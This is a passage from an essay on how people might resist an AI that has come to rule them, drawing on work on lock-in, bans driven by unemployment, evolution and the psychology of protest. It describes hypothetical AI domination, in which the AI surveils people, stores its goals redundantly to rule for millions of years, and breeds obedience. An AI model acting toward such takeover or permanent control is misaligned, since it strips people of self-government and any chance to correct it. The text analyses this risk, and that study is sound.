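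Foreign support would also be less reliable if the free country had to compete with the one the AI ruled. The pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe could lead the free country's leaders to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up. People might then have a choice between two dominant AIs. That could still help them if the AIs were rivals and wanted human allies, but the Tlaxcalans, who helped Cortés against the Aztecs, ended up under Spanish rule themselves.

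A world government would remove even this possibility. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan worries about moves towards one for this reason, and he also worries about technologies that would let totalitarian leaders rule for longer.

### Stopping AI before it is dominant

Resistance might be more likely to succeed while people can still strike and vote out governments. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) suggest that anger over lost jobs could lead to a lasting ban on the most advanced AI research. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who proposed using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a serious accident might never happen, or might happen too late, and that companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, which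 would be harder to do with mass unemployment.

In one scenario, AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain. Unions in many countries respond by demanding an enforceable ban, and small businesses that also face ruin join them. A ban that saved their jobs would also reduce the danger of a future AI ruler, even if most of these people didn't care about that danger.

The plan requires jobs to disappear suddenly. If they disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to oppose measures that reduce the harm from job losses, such as labour protections or a basic income. They accept that this is "ethically dubious". They also warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, make war more likely and increase the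 number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

One objection is that dangerous AI might arrive before AI has taken many jobs, because developing a model can be quicker than getting businesses to use it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying unless companies sell products, so widespread automation should come first. This is plausible but far from certain, because investors have funded unprofitable AI companies for years, and a company can use a new model for its own research before selling it.

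Angry workers might also ask for money instead of a ban on AI. The English unions that came after the Luddites mostly gave up trying to keep machines out and fought for better pay for working them. A government could offer people a share of AI's profits, which would cost it less than a ban and might divide the movement.

However, a coalition may not need to wait for mass unemployment. Americans who voted against data centres in 2026 did so mostly because of electricity bills, pollution and local control. They voted while people could still influence governments, though the votes do not amount to a global ban.

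### Adaptation over many generations

If people failed to stop an AI in time, their descendants might still defeat it. One argument for this comes from evolution. Cheetahs do not keep a permanent advantage over gazelles, because the gazelles that escape have more young. Similarly, the argument goes, people who found ways around an oppressive AI's control would do better and pass those methods on, through their genes or by teaching, and over thousands of generations the AI's power would begin to weaken. Supporters add that an AI with fixed values would be brittle, and that one whose values changed could not impose the same order for ever.

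But an AI could keep the same goals and still change its methods, far faster than people evolve. At 25 years to a generation, 10,000 human generations would take 250,000 years, nearly as long as our species has existed. An AI that revised its methods once a month would do so 300 times in one generation. Dodos died out within about a century after Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, far too soon to evolve a fear of people.

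Resistance is more likely to succeed through culture than through biological evolution, because people can learn new behavior much faster than they can evolve it. A method of avoiding surveillance could spread in months. But the AI could probably learn the method too, so people would have to keep it secret while teaching it to enough others to make a difference.

Evolution might make people more obedient. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of them behaved like dogs. An AI that gave obedient families more food, land or medical care could unintentionally have a similar effect on people. Butler's comparison with horses and dogs would then be more accurate than the comparison with gazelles.

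Under past dynasties and dictatorships, a ruler's death gave subjects a chance at change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that institutions run by AI could avoid such openings. People pass their values on imperfectly, and each new leader interprets them differently. An AI could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and use error correction to repair any corrupted copy. Finnveden and colleagues think such institutions could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

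They claim that this would be technologically feasible, not that it will happen. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists this idea among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

An AI might also face a succession problem. To improve itself, it would have to build a more capable system and make sure the new one shared its goals, which human developers cannot yet do reliably. Copies of the AI running in different places might also come to disagree. Such a failure could give people an opening even if they had done nothing to cause it, but they would need to notice it and still be able to govern themselves.

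### Whether people would try

People's beliefs about their chances affect whether they resist at all. A simple way to describe the decision is that someone will join if

*p* × *B* + *D* > *C*,

where *p* is how much one more person raises the chance of success, *B* is what that person would gain from success, *D* is the value of taking part for its own sake, and *C* is the expected cost. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used a formula like this in 1968 to explain why people vote. In any large movement *p* is tiny, so people mostly take part out of duty, anger, pride or loyalty to friends. Against an AI that nobody could defeat, *p* would be zero, but people might have as much pride as ever.

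Hopelessness still discourages most people from resisting. Daniel Hunter, who trains American activists, told Harvard Magazine that people living under authoritarian rule tend to think, "Me on my own, what can I do?" He uses Chenoweth's figures to persuade them that they have some power. If people decided that AI had made those figures obsolete, they might stop organising years before that was true. In the models of Granovetter and Kuran, people wait for others to act, so a widespread expectation of failure can stop even an angry population from protesting.

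A warning that time to resist is running out could therefore lead some people to act while they can and others to conclude that it is already too late. Sterri and Skjelbred describe a similar "anticipatory helplessness" among workers who see no point in retraining for jobs that AI will soon take.

Once an AI had become dominant, pessimism about resistance might be accurate. Many people would probably come to accept its rule, as participants in experiments by Laurin and colleagues did with restrictions they thought were certain. Others might hide their hostility, as people did in the Ukrainian districts that had suffered most from famine, and wait for the AI to weaken, which might never happen.

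A few people might fight a dominant AI even if they expected to lose. In April 1943, several hundred Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto rose against German troops with very few weapons and held out for nearly a month. Most did not expect to survive, but they knew the Germans were sending the ghetto's people to be killed, so obeying would not keep them safe. People whom an AI kept safe and comfortable would have much more to lose by rebelling.
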